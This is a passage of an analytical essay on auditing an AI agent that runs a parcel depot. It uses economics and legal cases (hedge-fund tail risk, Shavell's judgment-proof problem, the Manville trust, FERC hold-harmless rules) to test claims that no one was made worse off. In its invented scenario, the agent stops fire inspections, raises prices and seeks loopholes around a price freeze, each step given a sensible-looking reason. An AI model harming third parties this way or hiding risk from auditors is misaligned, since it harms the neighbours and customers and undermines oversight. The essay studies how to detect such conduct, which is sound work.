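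Estimates of leakage vary widely. Murray, McCarl and Lee estimated in *Estimating Leakage from Forest Carbon Sequestration Programs* (2004) that leakage from American forest projects ranges from under 10 to over 90 per cent, depending on the region and the type of project. California's offset rules assumed 20 per cent for projects that reduce logging. Barbara Haya argued in *The California Air Resources Board's U.S. Forest Offset Protocol Underestimates Leakage* (2019) that research supported a figure nearer 80 per cent, but the board defended its rules. If a landowner avoids 100,000 tonnes of emissions on her own land, the real saving is 80,000 tonnes at 20 per cent leakage and 20,000 tonnes at 80 per cent. In the simple formula, 20 per cent leakage means that buyers respond to price four times as strongly as other landowners do, and 80 per cent means the reverse.

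The auditor can look for drivers displaced from the loading bays by timing how long it takes to find a space on the surrounding streets, working outwards until the changes in search time match those on the street across town. Displacement can also reduce the loss. If the landlord lets the empty yard to a builder whose trucks used to stand in the bays, those trucks leave the street, and the other drivers lose less than the auditor would estimate by counting the parcel firm's vans.

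## Finding costs that were moved into future risk

The auditor can measure drivers' delays at the loading bays because they are happening now. When the parcel agent stopped the fire inspections, the depot's neighbours suffered no loss that anyone could measure. PJM's customers pay in advance for data centres that may never open, but with a deferred risk like this one, the owner saves money before others bear any loss.

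In the invented example, the inspections cost $4,000 a year. With them, the chance of a serious fire at the depot is 0.2 per cent a year, and without them it is 0.7 per cent. A fire would cost the neighbours $2 million. Their expected loss, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, rises from $4,000 to $14,000 a year, an increase of

(0.007 − 0.002) × $2,000,000 = $10,000

So the owner saves $4,000 by adding $10,000 a year to his neighbours' expected losses. If expected losses count as losses, this fails even the Kaldor-Hicks test.

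The agent may also have undone its compensation for the noise. Suppose the 40 households it paid are the neighbours who would suffer from a fire, and they share the risk equally. The fire risk adds $250 a year to each household's expected losses, but the compensation each household gets exceeds its loss from the noise by only $100.

### What ten quiet years can show

After the agent stops the inspections, the most likely result is that nothing happens. If each year's risk is independent of the last, the chance of getting through ten years without a fire is

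without inspections: 0.993¹⁰ = 93 per cent

with inspections: 0.998¹⁰ = 98 per cent

The owner will probably have a clean record either way. Without inspections, he will also have $40,000 in savings.

Suppose the auditor isn't sure whether the inspections did any good, and initially considers the higher and lower risks equally likely. After ten years without a fire, she should lower the probability of the higher risk only from 50 per cent to 49. She would need nearly 600 fire-free years to conclude that the lower risk was 20 times as likely as the higher one. A fire would be stronger evidence, but it wouldn't prove that the risk was higher, since even an inspected depot can burn down.

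She can't estimate the risk from one depot's history either. Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, gives the standard formula for the years of data needed to estimate a yearly probability p with a standard error of s:

years = p(1 − p) / s²

Estimating an annual risk of 5 per cent with a standard error of 1 percentage point takes 475 years of records. The depot's risk is smaller, so the estimate has to be more precise. Estimating a risk of 0.7 per cent with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 7,000 years of records, which an insurer covering 1,000 similar depots could collect in seven years. But owners who skip inspections may also be careless in other ways, so a simple comparison of inspected and uninspected depots could exaggerate the effect of inspections.

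### A fund that sold insurance against market falls

An investment fund can earn money much as the parcel agent saved it. Lo invented a hedge fund (a lightly regulated private investment fund) called Capital Decimation Partners and applied its strategy to actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999. The fund would have earned an average of 3.7 per cent a month, compared with 1.4 per cent for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. It would have lost money in only 6 of the 96 months, while the index fell in 36. It would have turned $10 million into about $282 million.

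The manager needed no talent for choosing investments. He sold put options, which work like insurance against a fall in the market. They paid the buyer only if the index fell by more than about 7 per cent within, at most, three months. In most months it didn't, and the fund kept the premiums. The fund lost 18 per cent in August 1998 and 16 per cent in September, but more than recovered in the next two months. A much steeper fall could have ruined it, but none happened in those eight years.

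Investors often judge a fund by its Sharpe ratio, which is its return above a safe interest rate divided by how much its returns vary. Capital Decimation Partners had a ratio of 1.94, compared with 0.98 for the index. The fund looked good by this measure because its returns varied fairly little compared with their size, and the data didn't include the rare large loss.

The parcel agent's equivalent of a premium is the $4,000 a year it saves in fees. The fund's investors at least chose to invest and kept the premiums until losses came, whereas the depot's neighbours had no say in the risk they bear and receive nothing for it.

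Comparing the firm with others that skip inspections could also mislead the auditor. Lo points out that few hedge-fund databases keep the histories of funds that have closed, so investors see mostly survivors. Similarly, if a fire tends to put a parcel firm out of business, the uninspected firms still operating will mostly be those that haven't had a fire.

### How often a gamble can pass for skill

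Foster and Young calculated how long a manager with no skill could keep appearing skilled in *The Hedge Fund Game* (2007). Suppose he has $1 and wants to appear to beat a safe investment by 10 per cent. He sells contracts that each pay $1 if the market falls below a certain level, and sets the level so that each contract sells for 9.09 cents. He sells 1.1 of them and collects 10 cents. If the market stays above the level, he has $1.10. If the market falls below it, he owes the buyers all $1.10.

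If the contracts are fairly priced, the market falls that far with a probability of 9.09 per cent, so the trick works 10 times out of 11. He can repeat it every year. The probability that he gets through ten years is

(1/1.1)¹⁰ = 38.6 per cent

During those years, the unskilled manager's record matches that of a skilled one who beats the safe investment by 10 per cent a year. Foster and Young consider a fund that starts with $100 million, where the manager takes 2 per cent of the fund each year and 20 per cent of the profits. If the safe investment returns 5 per cent, the unskilled manager can expect to earn more than $40 million over ten years, while the skilled one would earn more than $80 million.

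Delaying the manager's bonus until the end doesn't stop this. The fund will probably have collapsed by then, but if it survives, it will have grown so much that the expected bonus is still $43.3 million. Penalties for poor results don't separate skilled managers from unskilled ones either, because a penalty that keeps out unskilled managers who don't mind risk also keeps out skilled managers, who could earn more by investing the required deposit themselves. In the published version, *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (2010), Foster and Young conclude that no pay scheme can distinguish skilled from unskilled managers by their past returns alone.

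There is also a limit on how often such a gamble can succeed. Let X be the final value of a fund that starts at $1, measured against what the safe investment would have returned. The limit rests on two assumptions:

- The bets are fair or worse, so the average of X over all possible outcomes is at most 1. Foster and Young define a manager with no skill in this way, and require it in every period whatever has happened before.
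- The fund can't lose more than it has, so X is never below 0.

Let s be the probability that the fund reaches R or more. Those outcomes alone contribute at least s × R to the average, and the other outcomes can't bring it down because none is negative. Therefore

s × R ≤ average of X ≤ 1, which gives s ≤ 1/R

A manager who relies on fair bets can double a fund at most half the time. The option-selling strategy reaches a target of R times the starting fund with a probability of at least 1/R, so it can achieve the maximum possible success rate when the bets are fair.

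A very large gain is therefore some evidence of skill, since fair bets multiply a fund by 20 at most 5 per cent of the time. But if 1,000 managers try, about 50 may succeed by luck. A small gain is much weaker evidence, because a fair bet can produce one almost every time. If the parcel firm's owner had put aside $2 million of his own to cover a fire, a gain of $4,000 would multiply that fund by 1.002, which a fair bet could do 99.8 per cent of the time. Ending the inspections is worse than a fair bet, so it succeeds slightly less often, 99.5 per cent of the time counting only the fires they would have prevented. Nobody could detect that difference from a few years of accounts.

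### Inspecting the exposure

The auditor therefore has to examine how much damage each possible accident would do and who would bear it, and give little weight to past results. At the depot, she can ask what might start a fire, how far it could spread and who would be inside or next door. The old inspection reports are especially useful. If inspectors used to find six overheating battery chargers a year, that is better evidence of the danger than ten years without a fire, because faults are common enough to count.

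She could also ask an insurer for two quotes on $2 million of cover against damage to the neighbours, one with inspections and one without. At the example's probabilities, the quote without inspections should be higher by about $10,000 a year plus the insurer's costs and profit.

A complete log of the agent's decisions may not reveal the risk those decisions create. Lo describes a second invented fund that reports its weekly holdings in 500 securities. For the one security he shows, the fund buys more shares when the price falls and sells when it rises. These trades have the same effect as selling a put option on 10 million shares, so the fund would lose heavily if the price collapsed, yet they look like ordinary bargain hunting. An agent could likewise move chargers closer together, stack parcels higher and delay replacing smoke detectors, with a sensible reason for each. The auditor would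 learn more by asking what would happen if one of the chargers caught fire tonight.

If the same agent runs many depots, she should also ask whether they could burn in the same week. Lo gives an example of two funds whose returns are almost unrelated in normal times but move together in a catastrophe with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The correlation between them over all periods is less than 1 per cent, so the usual statistics would not reveal the connection. Depots that use the same chargers and skip the same checks might also look unrelated until a heatwave starts fires at several of them.

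Exposing people to rare disasters isn't always wrong. Lo notes that catastrophe reinsurers, which insure other insurers against disasters, take on this kind of risk knowingly and set their reserves to match. The parcel firm's accounts show the $4,000 it saved, but the example includes no reserve for a fire.

### A firm that could not pay for the fire

The threat of a lawsuit may not stop the owner from ending the inspections. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains why. A party is judgment-proof if it can't pay the full amount that a court orders. Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 exactly like one that makes him liable for $30,000, because he can't lose more than he has.

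In Shavell's model, a party can spend x on care to reduce the probability p(x) of an accident that causes a loss of L. The best level of care for everyone together minimises

x + p(x) × L

If the party has only y in assets, which is less than L, and doesn't mind risk, it instead minimises

x + p(x) × y

It therefore takes too little care, and if its assets are small enough it takes none.

Suppose the law makes the parcel firm's owner liable for any fire at the depot, whatever precautions he took (strict liability). The inspections cost him $4,000 and cut the chance of losing the firm's assets by half a percentage point. They pay for themselves only if the firm has more than $800,000 in assets, since half a percent of $800,000 is $4,000. If the firm has $300,000, the owner is better off without inspections, and a fire leaves $1.7 million of damage unpaid.

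The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, where the owner is liable only if he failed to take proper care. If a court would count the inspections as proper care, paying for them removes the whole 0.7 per cent chance of losing the firm's assets in a lawsuit, so they pay for themselves once the assets exceed about $571,000. A firm worth $700,000 would keep the inspectors under a negligence rule but not under strict liability.

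An owner who can't cover the possible loss has little reason to buy liability insurance. In Shavell's example, 70 per cent of the premium for $100,000 of cover would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the insured person's victims. For a parcel firm with $300,000, the share would be 85 per cent. Shavell shows that such an owner will buy no insurance if he is also indifferent to risk. This is a particular concern with AI agents, because an agent that simply maximises expected profit is indifferent to risk.

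If the firm is insured, the effect on safety depends on what the insurer can check. Shavell contrasts safety devices, which an insurer can verify cheaply, with the quality of operator training at a nuclear plant, which is harder to verify. Fire inspections are easy to verify, so an insurer could make them a condition of cover.

*When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* notes that under some conditions, having few assets leads people to take too much care rather than too little. One reason is that money spent on precautions is no longer there for a court to take after an accident. The paper argues that this excess care can't happen when precautions only make accidents less severe, not less likely.

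The auditor should therefore compare the firm's assets and insurance with the largest loss it could cause. An owner with several depots could put each one in a separate company, so the auditor also needs to know which company would have to pay for the loss. Lawmakers can also require minimum assets or insurance, but Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this may undesirably shut out some small firms.

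### The Manville asbestos trust

Paying today's victims can leave less for later ones. Manville, once the largest American producer of asbestos, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 while people were suing it over their illnesses. In 1988 its reorganisation plan created a trust to take over these claims. Asbestos diseases can take decades to appear, so the trust had to pay people who were already ill and keep enough for people who didn't yet know they would become ill.

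Lederer (2005), the trust's chief financial officer, described what followed to the US Senate in *Recent Developments in Assessing Future Asbestos Claims Under the FAIR Act*. The trust began with about $2.2 billion and hoped to pay in full the 83,000 to 100,000 claims it expected over its whole life. It received more than 100,000 in the first year.

In July 1990 the Manville trust for asbestos victims ran out of cash and a judge halted nearly all payments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Manville Trust for Asbestos Victims to Get Cash Infusion* (1990). Manville later agreed to contribute up to $520 million more. By July 1994 the trust had paid 30,000 people more than $1 billion, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported. Another 200,000 had filed claims worth an estimated $5 billion to $6 billion.

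| Period | Share of each claim's value paid | Payment on a claim valued at $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| From 1988 | 100% | $200,000 |
| 1990 to 1995 | Most payments halted | Usually nothing yet |
| Under the 1995 plan | 10% | $20,000 |
| From June 2001 | 5% | $10,000 |

Lederer gives 1990 as the year the payment rate was cut to 10 per cent. A court declared that year that the trust couldn't pay everyone in full, but the plan that put the cut into practice came in 1995. Gori Law's *Asbestos Trust Fund Payouts for Mesothelioma Victims* puts the more recent rate at 5.1 per cent and cites a 2021 notice of an increase.

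Austern (2002) testified that the trust had paid over $2.9 billion to about 500,000 people by August 2002. Based on this and the 1994 figures, the first 30,000 people received an average of more than $33,000 each, and everyone after them roughly $4,000. Some of the gap is probably because later claimants had milder illnesses, since claims for other conditions grew much faster than claims for cancer. But two people with the same disease could still receive very different sums depending on when they claimed.

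The early claimants weren't at fault, and the result could have come about without anyone intending it. In 1983, Alexander Walker's central estimate was 45,000 claims by 2009. He warned that the total could exceed 600,000 if large numbers of people with only slight changes on their X-rays made claims. They did, and by September 2005 the trust had received over 690,000 claims. Lederer saw no way to pay people who were already ill anything in their lifetimes without relying on forecasts.

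People who have already claimed want full payment quickly, while people who fall ill later need the trust to hold money back. RAND researchers quoted by the Southeast Texas Record describe the two groups' interests as "often divergent". An auditor in 1989 could have collected receipts showing that people had been paid in full, but she would also have had to ask how many more people the same fund would need to pay. An auditor should ask the parcel firm the same question if it paid the households from a reserve that is also meant to cover future accidents.

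### Is someone worse off if the fire never comes?

Manville's later claimants became ill, but a risk shifted onto others may never cause harm. Suppose the depot goes without inspections for ten years, never catches fire, and then brings the inspectors back. The neighbours faced a higher risk for a decade, but no fire damaged their houses. Whether the agent made them worse off depends on whether one judges the risk before or after the outcome is known.

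One can judge losses after the event by comparing what happened to each person with what would otherwise have happened to her. The neighbours lost nothing on this view. Someone is worse off only if her house burns down and the inspections would have saved it. Krakovna and colleagues take the same approach to the person who might knock over a vase. The view fits the ordinary meaning of "worse off", since most people wouldn't say that a neighbour who never heard about the inspections and lived to 90 in the same house had suffered a loss.

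The best objection is that this view can't guide an agent that has to decide in advance, and it makes gambling with other people's property look harmless. Suppose an agent ends inspections at 1,000 depots. At each one, the chance that this causes a fire within a year is only half a per cent, so the agent can say that each decision will probably hurt no one. But the chance of at least one extra fire somewhere is

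1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ = 99.3 per cent

The firm can't rely on compensating people after each fire, because it may not have the money and wouldn't know which fires to pay for. If inspections cut a depot's yearly fire risk from 0.7 to 0.2 per cent, they would have prevented five out of every seven fires at uninspected depots, but usually nobody could tell which five.

An assessment made before the event compares people's prospects. The neighbours are worse off as soon as the inspections stop, because each now faces a greater chance of losing her home. Shavell judges outcomes in this way when he asks whether a different arrangement would raise the expected welfare of both the injurer and the victim. Similarly, if a thief takes a lottery ticket before the draw, the owner has lost something even if the number doesn't come up. She could have sold the ticket, and the inspections may also affect what a neighbour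 could sell her house for, since a buyer who knew about them might well pay less for a house near the depot once they stopped.

The strongest objection to this view is that a payment can satisfy it and still cover almost none of the actual victims' losses. Suppose 100 neighbours share the fire risk equally, and the firm pays each of them $100 a year, exactly the extra loss each can expect on average. If they don't mind risk, the payment leaves nobody worse off before any fire happens. Then an extra fire costs each of them $20,000, and each has received only $100. Hardly anyone would accept the firm's claim that it had left no one worse off.

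Insurance removes much of this disagreement. At a fair price, $100 buys a neighbour $20,000 of cover against the extra fire. If she has that cover, she is no worse off financially whether or not the fire happens. Insurance can't compensate a neighbour who dies in the fire, so the two views still differ widely on risks to life.

For the parcel firm, the before-the-event view seems better, because the constraint is meant to govern what the agent may do, and the agent has to decide before anyone knows whether there will be a fire. The auditor should record an expected loss of $10,000 for each year without inspections. That is an underestimate for neighbours who dislike risk, since they would together pay more than $10,000 to avoid the risk of a fire. If there is a fire, the auditor still has to look at what each person actually lost, because the $10,000 is an average over 200 years and wouldn't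 cover the damage.

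## Adding up the account and paying the losers it finds

The auditor now has a yearly figure for every group she has found, including the neighbours' expected loss from fire, and she can enter all the figures in one account.

| Group | How the figure arises | Gain or loss a year |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | $28,000 night schedule + $15,000 prices + $5,000 yard + $4,000 inspections − $24,000 compensation | +$28,000 |
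| 40 households | $24,000 received − $20,000 lost to noise | +$4,000 |
| 20,000 customers | 3 cents on each of 500,000 parcels | −$15,000 |
| 6,000 other users of the bays | 500 hours at $18 an hour | −$9,000 |
| Neighbours exposed to a fire | Expected loss from ending the inspections | −$10,000 |
| Total | | −$2,000 |

The owner is $28,000 ahead, exactly as if he had introduced the night schedule and paid nobody. The account fails the Pareto test because three groups lost. It also fails the Kaldor-Hicks test because the winners gained $32,000 and the losers lost $34,000.

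The compensation and the price rise move money from one group to another, so they cancel out in the total. The other changes don't:

night schedule: $28,000 − $20,000 = +$8,000

vans: $5,000 − $9,000 = −$4,000

inspections: $4,000 − $10,000 = −$6,000

So the night schedule was worth introducing, but the two cuts cost other people more than they saved the owner.

### Why a positive total would not be enough

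If the agent had kept the fire inspections and done everything else the same, the owner would have gained $24,000 and the neighbours would have lost nothing, so the total would be +$4,000. The account would pass the Kaldor-Hicks test, but customers and drivers would still have lost $24,000 between them.

Each line of the account is itself a total, and it can hide losers in the same way. The lines also describe roles, and one person can have several. If each of the 40 households also bears an equal share of the fire risk and is an average customer and driver, its account is

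$100 − $250 − $0.75 − $1.50 = −$152.25

The table lists the households as winners, but every one of them has lost overall. The auditor should add up what happened to each person before asking whether anyone is worse off.

People in the same role can also lose different amounts, as the courier at the loading bays did. If the firm sent every customer 75 cents, the customers' line would read zero, but a shop that sends 2,000 parcels a year would still be $59.25 worse off. The firm can avoid this because its sales log shows how many parcels each customer sent, but it has no record of how long each driver spent looking for a space.

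Governments usually have to compensate people without such a log. *Pigou Creates Losers* (Sallee, 2019) examines a gasoline tax meant to reduce carbon emissions. The tax does more good than harm, and the government could use the revenue to compensate the people who pay it. But it can't refund each household's tax, because people would then have no reason to buy less gasoline. It has to base the payments on something else, such as family size, income or location.

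In an invented example, two households look identical to the government. One pays $100 in gasoline tax, the other pays $300, and each gains $20 from the lower emissions. If the government splits the $400 of revenue equally, the first household ends up $120 ahead and the second $80 behind, although together they are $40 better off. To keep the second household from losing, the government would have to pay it $280. Because it can't tell the two apart, it would have to pay both of them that amount, for a total of $560, which is $160 more than it collected.

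Sallee derives a general condition for payments to leave nobody worse off. The characteristics that determine the payments must predict each household's burden precisely enough, and the smaller the policy's average gain, the more precise the prediction must be. When he tested this on American survey data, family structure, location and income predicted only about a third of the variation in household spending on gasoline. More than a third of households still lost under the most detailed payment scheme he tried. Spending on natural gas, electricity, alcohol and tobacco was no easier to predict.

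These results are probably optimistic, because Sallee assumes that nobody changes their behaviour to qualify for a larger payment. He worries that losers can block a good policy, but he doesn't conclude that governments should abandon such taxes. A government that wants the greatest total welfare has no special reason to protect everyone's present position, whereas a firm that has promised to leave no one worse off can't dismiss its losers so easily.

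### When refunds raise the price again

The firm could try to offset the customers' loss by refunding their $15,000. Suppose it sends each customer a fixed sum based on the parcels she has already sent, and pays for the refunds the way it paid the households, with a charge on every parcel. At the pass-through of 0.625 calculated earlier, customers bear 62.5 per cent of that charge through higher prices. They lose another $9,375, which the firm has to refund too.

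| Round | Amount the firm pays out | Charge per parcel | Amount customers pay in higher prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, to the households | $24,000 | 4.8 cents | $15,000 |
| 2, to the customers | $15,000 | 3.0 cents | $9,375 |
| 3, to the customers | $9,375 | 1.9 cents | $5,859 |
| 4, to the customers | $5,859 | 1.2 cents | $3,662 |
| All rounds | $64,000 | 12.8 cents | $40,000 |

Each round is 0.625 times the one before, so the payments add up to

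$24,000 × (1 + 0.625 + 0.625² + …) = $24,000 / (1 − 0.625) = $64,000

The firm doesn't have to work through the rounds one at a time. It can look for a total, G, that already includes the refunds G itself makes necessary:

G = $24,000 + 0.625 × G

This also gives $64,000. The households receive $24,000 of it and the customers receive $40,000, which is what they pay in higher prices. The owner bears the remaining $24,000, as he would have if he had paid the households a lump sum.

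The only real difference from the lump sum is waste. The price is now 8 cents higher, so customers send about 12,000 fewer parcels, and the loss on those parcels is

½ × $0.128 × 12,000 = $768

Customers bear about $480 of this, because a refund for parcels they sent doesn't cover the ones they gave up sending. The firm would also have to pay to issue the refunds.

The firm is more likely to stop too early than to finish the rounds. Suppose it refunds $15,000 once and shows the auditor receipts that match the loss she reported. But customers have paid $9,375 more to finance the refund, so she has to ask how the firm funded the remedy, just as she asked how it funded the original payment.

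The rounds add up to a finite sum only if pass-through is below 1. If it is exactly 1, every refund creates a new loss of the same size, so the firm never finishes repaying its customers. If it is 1.41, as it was for one of the demand curves considered earlier, the first payment costs customers $33,840, and refunding that sum costs them another $47,714. These amounts are rough because pass-through would change as the price rose, but as long as it stayed above 1, each refund would cost customers more than it gave them.

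It would be much simpler to put the price back to $6 and have the owner pay the compensation himself. He could also refund the $15,000 from his own profits as a lump sum.

### Whether the owner can pay everyone

Even with lump sums, the owner can't compensate all the losers from what he gained. They lost $34,000 and he gained $28,000, so he is $6,000 short. Taking back the households' $4,000 would close only part of the gap, and if those households are the neighbours exposed to a fire, he would be taking it from people who have already lost.

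He can do better in future years by reversing the two cuts, if the landlord hasn't let the yard to someone else. This costs him $9,000 a year and leaves him $19,000 ahead, and the drivers and neighbours no longer lose anything. If he also gives up the $15,000 from the price rise, he keeps $4,000, the households keep $4,000, and nobody in the account is worse off. This is the lump-sum alternative that the agent passed over at the start.

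It is harder to compensate people for losses from the year that has already passed. The firm could put a credit on each customer's next bill, but it doesn't know who the 6,000 drivers are. The city might accept $9,000 to add loading spaces, which would help future parkers but not necessarily the drivers who lost time. The neighbours' risk for that year is also over. If there was no fire, the auditor has to decide whether they should still receive the $10,000. She assessed the risk as it stood before anyone knew whether there would be a fire, which suggests that they should.

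### When a government compensates workers

Governments that want to compensate people for economic change face the same circular problem on a much larger scale. Suppose robots lower some workers' wages and raise others'. Kaldor and Hicks imagined that the winners could pay the losers in lump sums set separately for each person. A government doesn't know enough about each person to do this, so it has to use something like the income tax, which changes how much people work. If enough people work more or less, wages change again and create new losers.

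Schulz, Tsyvinski and Werquin (2023), in *Generalized compensation principle*, work out what tax reform would return everyone to where they started. Take a worker who earns y a year and pays tax at the marginal rate m, meaning that she pays m on her last dollar of income. Let s be the percentage change in her wage caused by the robots, and let w be any further change caused by the way people respond, including their response to the reform. If c is the change in her tax bill, she ends up where she started when

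c = (1 − m) × y × (s + w)

If her wage falls, the right-hand side is negative, and she gets a tax cut equal to the after-tax pay she lost. This would be easy to calculate if w were zero. But w depends on how much everyone works, which depends on everyone's tax changes, so the government can't work out one person's compensation without knowing everybody else's. This is a fixed-point problem. The equation for G above is a simple example, because G appears on both sides.

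The working version of the paper, *Generalized Compensation Principle* (2022), shows how compensation can create new losers. Suppose a disruption cuts wages by 1 per cent only for people who earn $60,000. Each loses $600 before tax and $461 after tax. The obvious remedy is a tax cut of $461 at that income. The disruption didn't hurt people who earn slightly less than $60,000, but their tax bills now fall sharply as their incomes approach $60,000. They work more, which pushes down the wage for their kind of work and leaves them worse off than before.

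The full solution spreads smaller tax cuts over everyone who earns less than the people who were hurt, so that tax bills don't change abruptly at one income. It also accounts for how one group's work affects another group's wages. Schulz and colleagues calculate this part in rounds, compensating for the first wage changes, then for the changes that this causes, and so on until the remaining changes are negligible. Tsyvinski and Werquin (2017), in an earlier paper also called *Generalized Compensation Principle*, named this the "compensation of compensation" effect.

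The formula is exact only for very small disruptions, so the researchers simulated larger ones that mainly hurt middle-income workers. The reform offset at least 95 per cent of the losses when wages fell by 1 per cent, 78 per cent when they fell by 5 per cent, and 53 per cent when they fell by 10 per cent. The last figure understates how well the reform compensated the losers, because it also counts overpayments as errors. Among workers still worse off after a 10 per cent fall, the reform covered at least 87 per cent of the loss. That might be good policy, but it still breaks a rule that nobody may lose.

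They then applied the formula to robots in the United States, where the number of robots rose by about one per thousand workers between 1990 and 2007. By existing estimates, an increase of this size cut wages by 0.76 per cent for workers at the 10th percentile, who earned about $9,500 a year, and raised them by 0.06 per cent at the 85th percentile. The compensating reform cuts the lower-paid worker's taxes by $70, or 97 per cent of her lost income. It also cuts the higher-paid worker's taxes by $58, although the robots had raised her wage, because the rest of the reform would otherwise leave her worse off.

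One more robot per thousand workers leaves the government with a deficit of $145. The model sets the population to one, so this is in effect an average per person. The robots alone would have cost the government $47 in lost revenue, and compensating everyone accounts for the other $98.

A deficit means that the winners could not fully compensate the losers by this method. Someone has to cover the $145, and whoever does ends up worse off than before the robots. Schulz and colleagues call a disruption "compensable" only if the government can restore everyone's position without a deficit. They note that a disruption can raise both total income and tax revenue and still fail this test, because the taxes used for compensation discourage people from working. Someone who claims that the winners could pay should therefore say how, and count what that method costs.

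Robots may still create enough wealth to compensate workers. Firms in the model earn no profits, so the result leaves out whatever the robots' owners gain, and a tax on those gains might cover the deficit. The model also assumes that a disruption affects everyone on the same income equally. Sallee's data suggest this can be badly wrong, at least for gasoline, since households with similar incomes spend very different amounts on it. If robots hurt one worker on $30,000 and help another, a tax cut for everyone on $30,000 can't give each of them the right amount.

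The parcel firm has an easier task than a government. It knows who gained, and he can simply pay.

### How sure the auditor has to be

The account gives one number for each group, but the auditor has estimated most of these numbers, so she should report a range for each. Suppose her ranges in the invented example are as follows.

| Group | Best estimate | Range | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | +$28,000 | +$13,000 to +$28,000 | Gained |
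| Households | +$4,000 | $0 to +$8,000 | No loss as a group |
| Customers | −$15,000 | −$15,000 to −$10,000 | Lost |
| Users of the bays | −$9,000 | −$12,000 to −$6,000 | Lost |
| Neighbours | −$10,000 | −$20,000 to $0 | Not shown |

The owner gained $13,000 if the firm has so little competition that the price rise earned him nothing after subtracting the margin on lost parcels. The households' range assumes the noise cost each of them between $400 and $600. Customers lost only $10,000 if the price would have risen by a cent anyway. An error of one second per stop changes the estimate for the bays by $3,000. The neighbours' range is the widest because the inspections may have cut the yearly chance of a fire by anywhere from zero to one percentage point.

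The total lies between −$34,000 and +$15,000, so the auditor can't tell whether the changes did more good than harm. The most favourable figures in the table add up to +$20,000, $5,000 above the upper limit, because they can't all be true at once. If customers lost $5,000 less because the price would have risen anyway, the price rise also earned the owner $5,000 less. The auditor can still reject the claim that no one lost, because even the most favourable figures show losses for customers and drivers.

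The auditor should answer "not shown" when no group has clearly lost but at least one may have. Suppose the firm had restored its old price and moved the vans back to the yard. Only the neighbours' line would then be in doubt, because she couldn't tell whether they had lost. She should give the same answer if the firm has deleted a record she needs, or if her method was too weak to find a loss of the size she is looking for. The survey of customers was too weak in this way, since it had only a one in four chance of detecting their loss. When she reports that she found nothing, she should also report the smallest loss she could have found.

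A claim about everyone is harder to prove than a claim about one group. Suppose each of the five ranges has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true figure, and the errors are unrelated. The chance that all five do is

0.95⁵ = 77 per cent

To be 95 per cent sure of the whole account, the auditor needs to be about 99 per cent sure of each line, so her ranges will be wider and she will mark more lines "not shown". Adding groups widens the ranges further, so an auditor who checks more groups will clear fewer firms.

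### Who has to prove it

The burden of proof matters a great deal when it is uncertain whether customers lost. If they must prove that they did, the firm wins every case in which the data are poor, and it controls much of the data. Requiring the firm to prove that they didn't gives it a reason to keep its vehicle records and inspection reports.

When electricity companies merge, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) considers whether the deal will raise customers' rates. Companies often offer a hold-harmless commitment, which is a promise not to charge customers for the costs of the deal. According to FERC's *News Release* (2015), which announced a proposal to tighten these promises, the companies still have the burden of showing that the deal won't have an adverse effect on rates.

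They also have to support exceptions with evidence. National Law Review's *FERC Issues Policy Statement Clarifying Hold Harmless Commitments Under FPA § 203* explains that to exclude certain costs from its promise, such as the cost of combining two firms' operations, a company must show with specific data that customers get matching benefits. The parcel firm could face a similar rule. If it said night deliveries were worth 3 cents a parcel to its customers, it would have to show how much faster their parcels arrived and what that was worth to them.

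The burden of proof needs limits, because a parcel firm can't check everyone in town, and a rule that required it to would make every honest claim fail. The firm could be required to produce records for each of the seven routes described earlier, and to answer for any group that someone else plausibly says lost more than the cut-off for trifling losses. If it does both and nothing turns up, the auditor can accept the claim and say which groups she checked.

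The firm shouldn't have to disprove every accusation about its motives, though. Showing that customers paid more because of this payment is enough to show that someone lost. Anyone who also claims, perhaps to have the agent shut down, that the agent raised the price in order to recover the payment should have to provide evidence, such as a dated plan in the agent's notes.

### Limiting the source of the money beforehand

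Timing drivers on several streets, collecting other carriers' prices and hiring a fire engineer could easily cost more than the $28,000 the owner gained, and the results arrive after people have lost their money. An alternative is to restrict the sources of compensation before the agent pays it. The auditor then only has to check whether the firm kept to the restrictions, which she can often do from a price list, a lease and a set of inspection dates.

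One such restriction is to pay the households a lump sum from a separate account that holds only the owner's gains from the night schedule. This costs him little beyond bookkeeping, although he may have to advance the money, because the noise starts at once but the savings build up over the year. The account also gives the auditor a simple way to check whether the gains covered the compensation. If the night schedule saved only $20,000, at least $4,000 of the compensation must have come from somewhere else.

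The account doesn't protect customers by itself, because money is interchangeable. The agent could pay the households from the account and raise the price the next day. It could also count the $5,000 saved on the yard as one of the owner's gains. The fixed payment helps more, but an agent that had been charging less than it could might still raise its price when the bill arrives.

The firm could therefore promise to hold its price at $6, keep the yard and continue the inspections. Regulators already accept promises like this. Merging electricity companies have offered protections such as rate freezes, rate reductions, and hold-harmless commitments that often last five years (Morgan Lewis, 2015).

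A price freeze becomes costly if the firm's other costs rise. Suppose higher fuel prices add 3 cents to the cost of every parcel, or $15,000 in total. The owner would normally bear $5,625 and pass on the rest, but with a frozen price he bears all of it. He can avoid this by linking his price to what other carriers charge, which brings back the risk that his agent will persuade them to raise their prices. A promise to keep the inspections has a drawback too, because it could stop the firm from switching to a better way of preventing fires.

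The main loophole in a freeze is that it covers only what it names. The agent can still add a fuel surcharge, deliver later or pay suppliers less. An agent that maximises the owner's gain has more reason to look for such routes once its better options are closed, so the auditor still needs to check them. The freeze leaves her fewer routes to check, and she should include surcharges and delivery times, the easiest ways around a fixed price.

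The freeze will also end eventually. If the owner pays the households $24,000 a year for five years and then raises the price by 3 cents, he recovers the $120,000 in eight years. In 2015 FERC proposed to stop accepting hold-harmless commitments with time limits for much the same reason. Gibson Dunn's *FERC Proposes Changes to Its Merger Review Process* reports FERC's concern that companies might arrange to recover their costs after the commitments expired. It also explains that the limits existed because a merger's costs become harder to identify over time and tend to shrink until they are not worth tracking.

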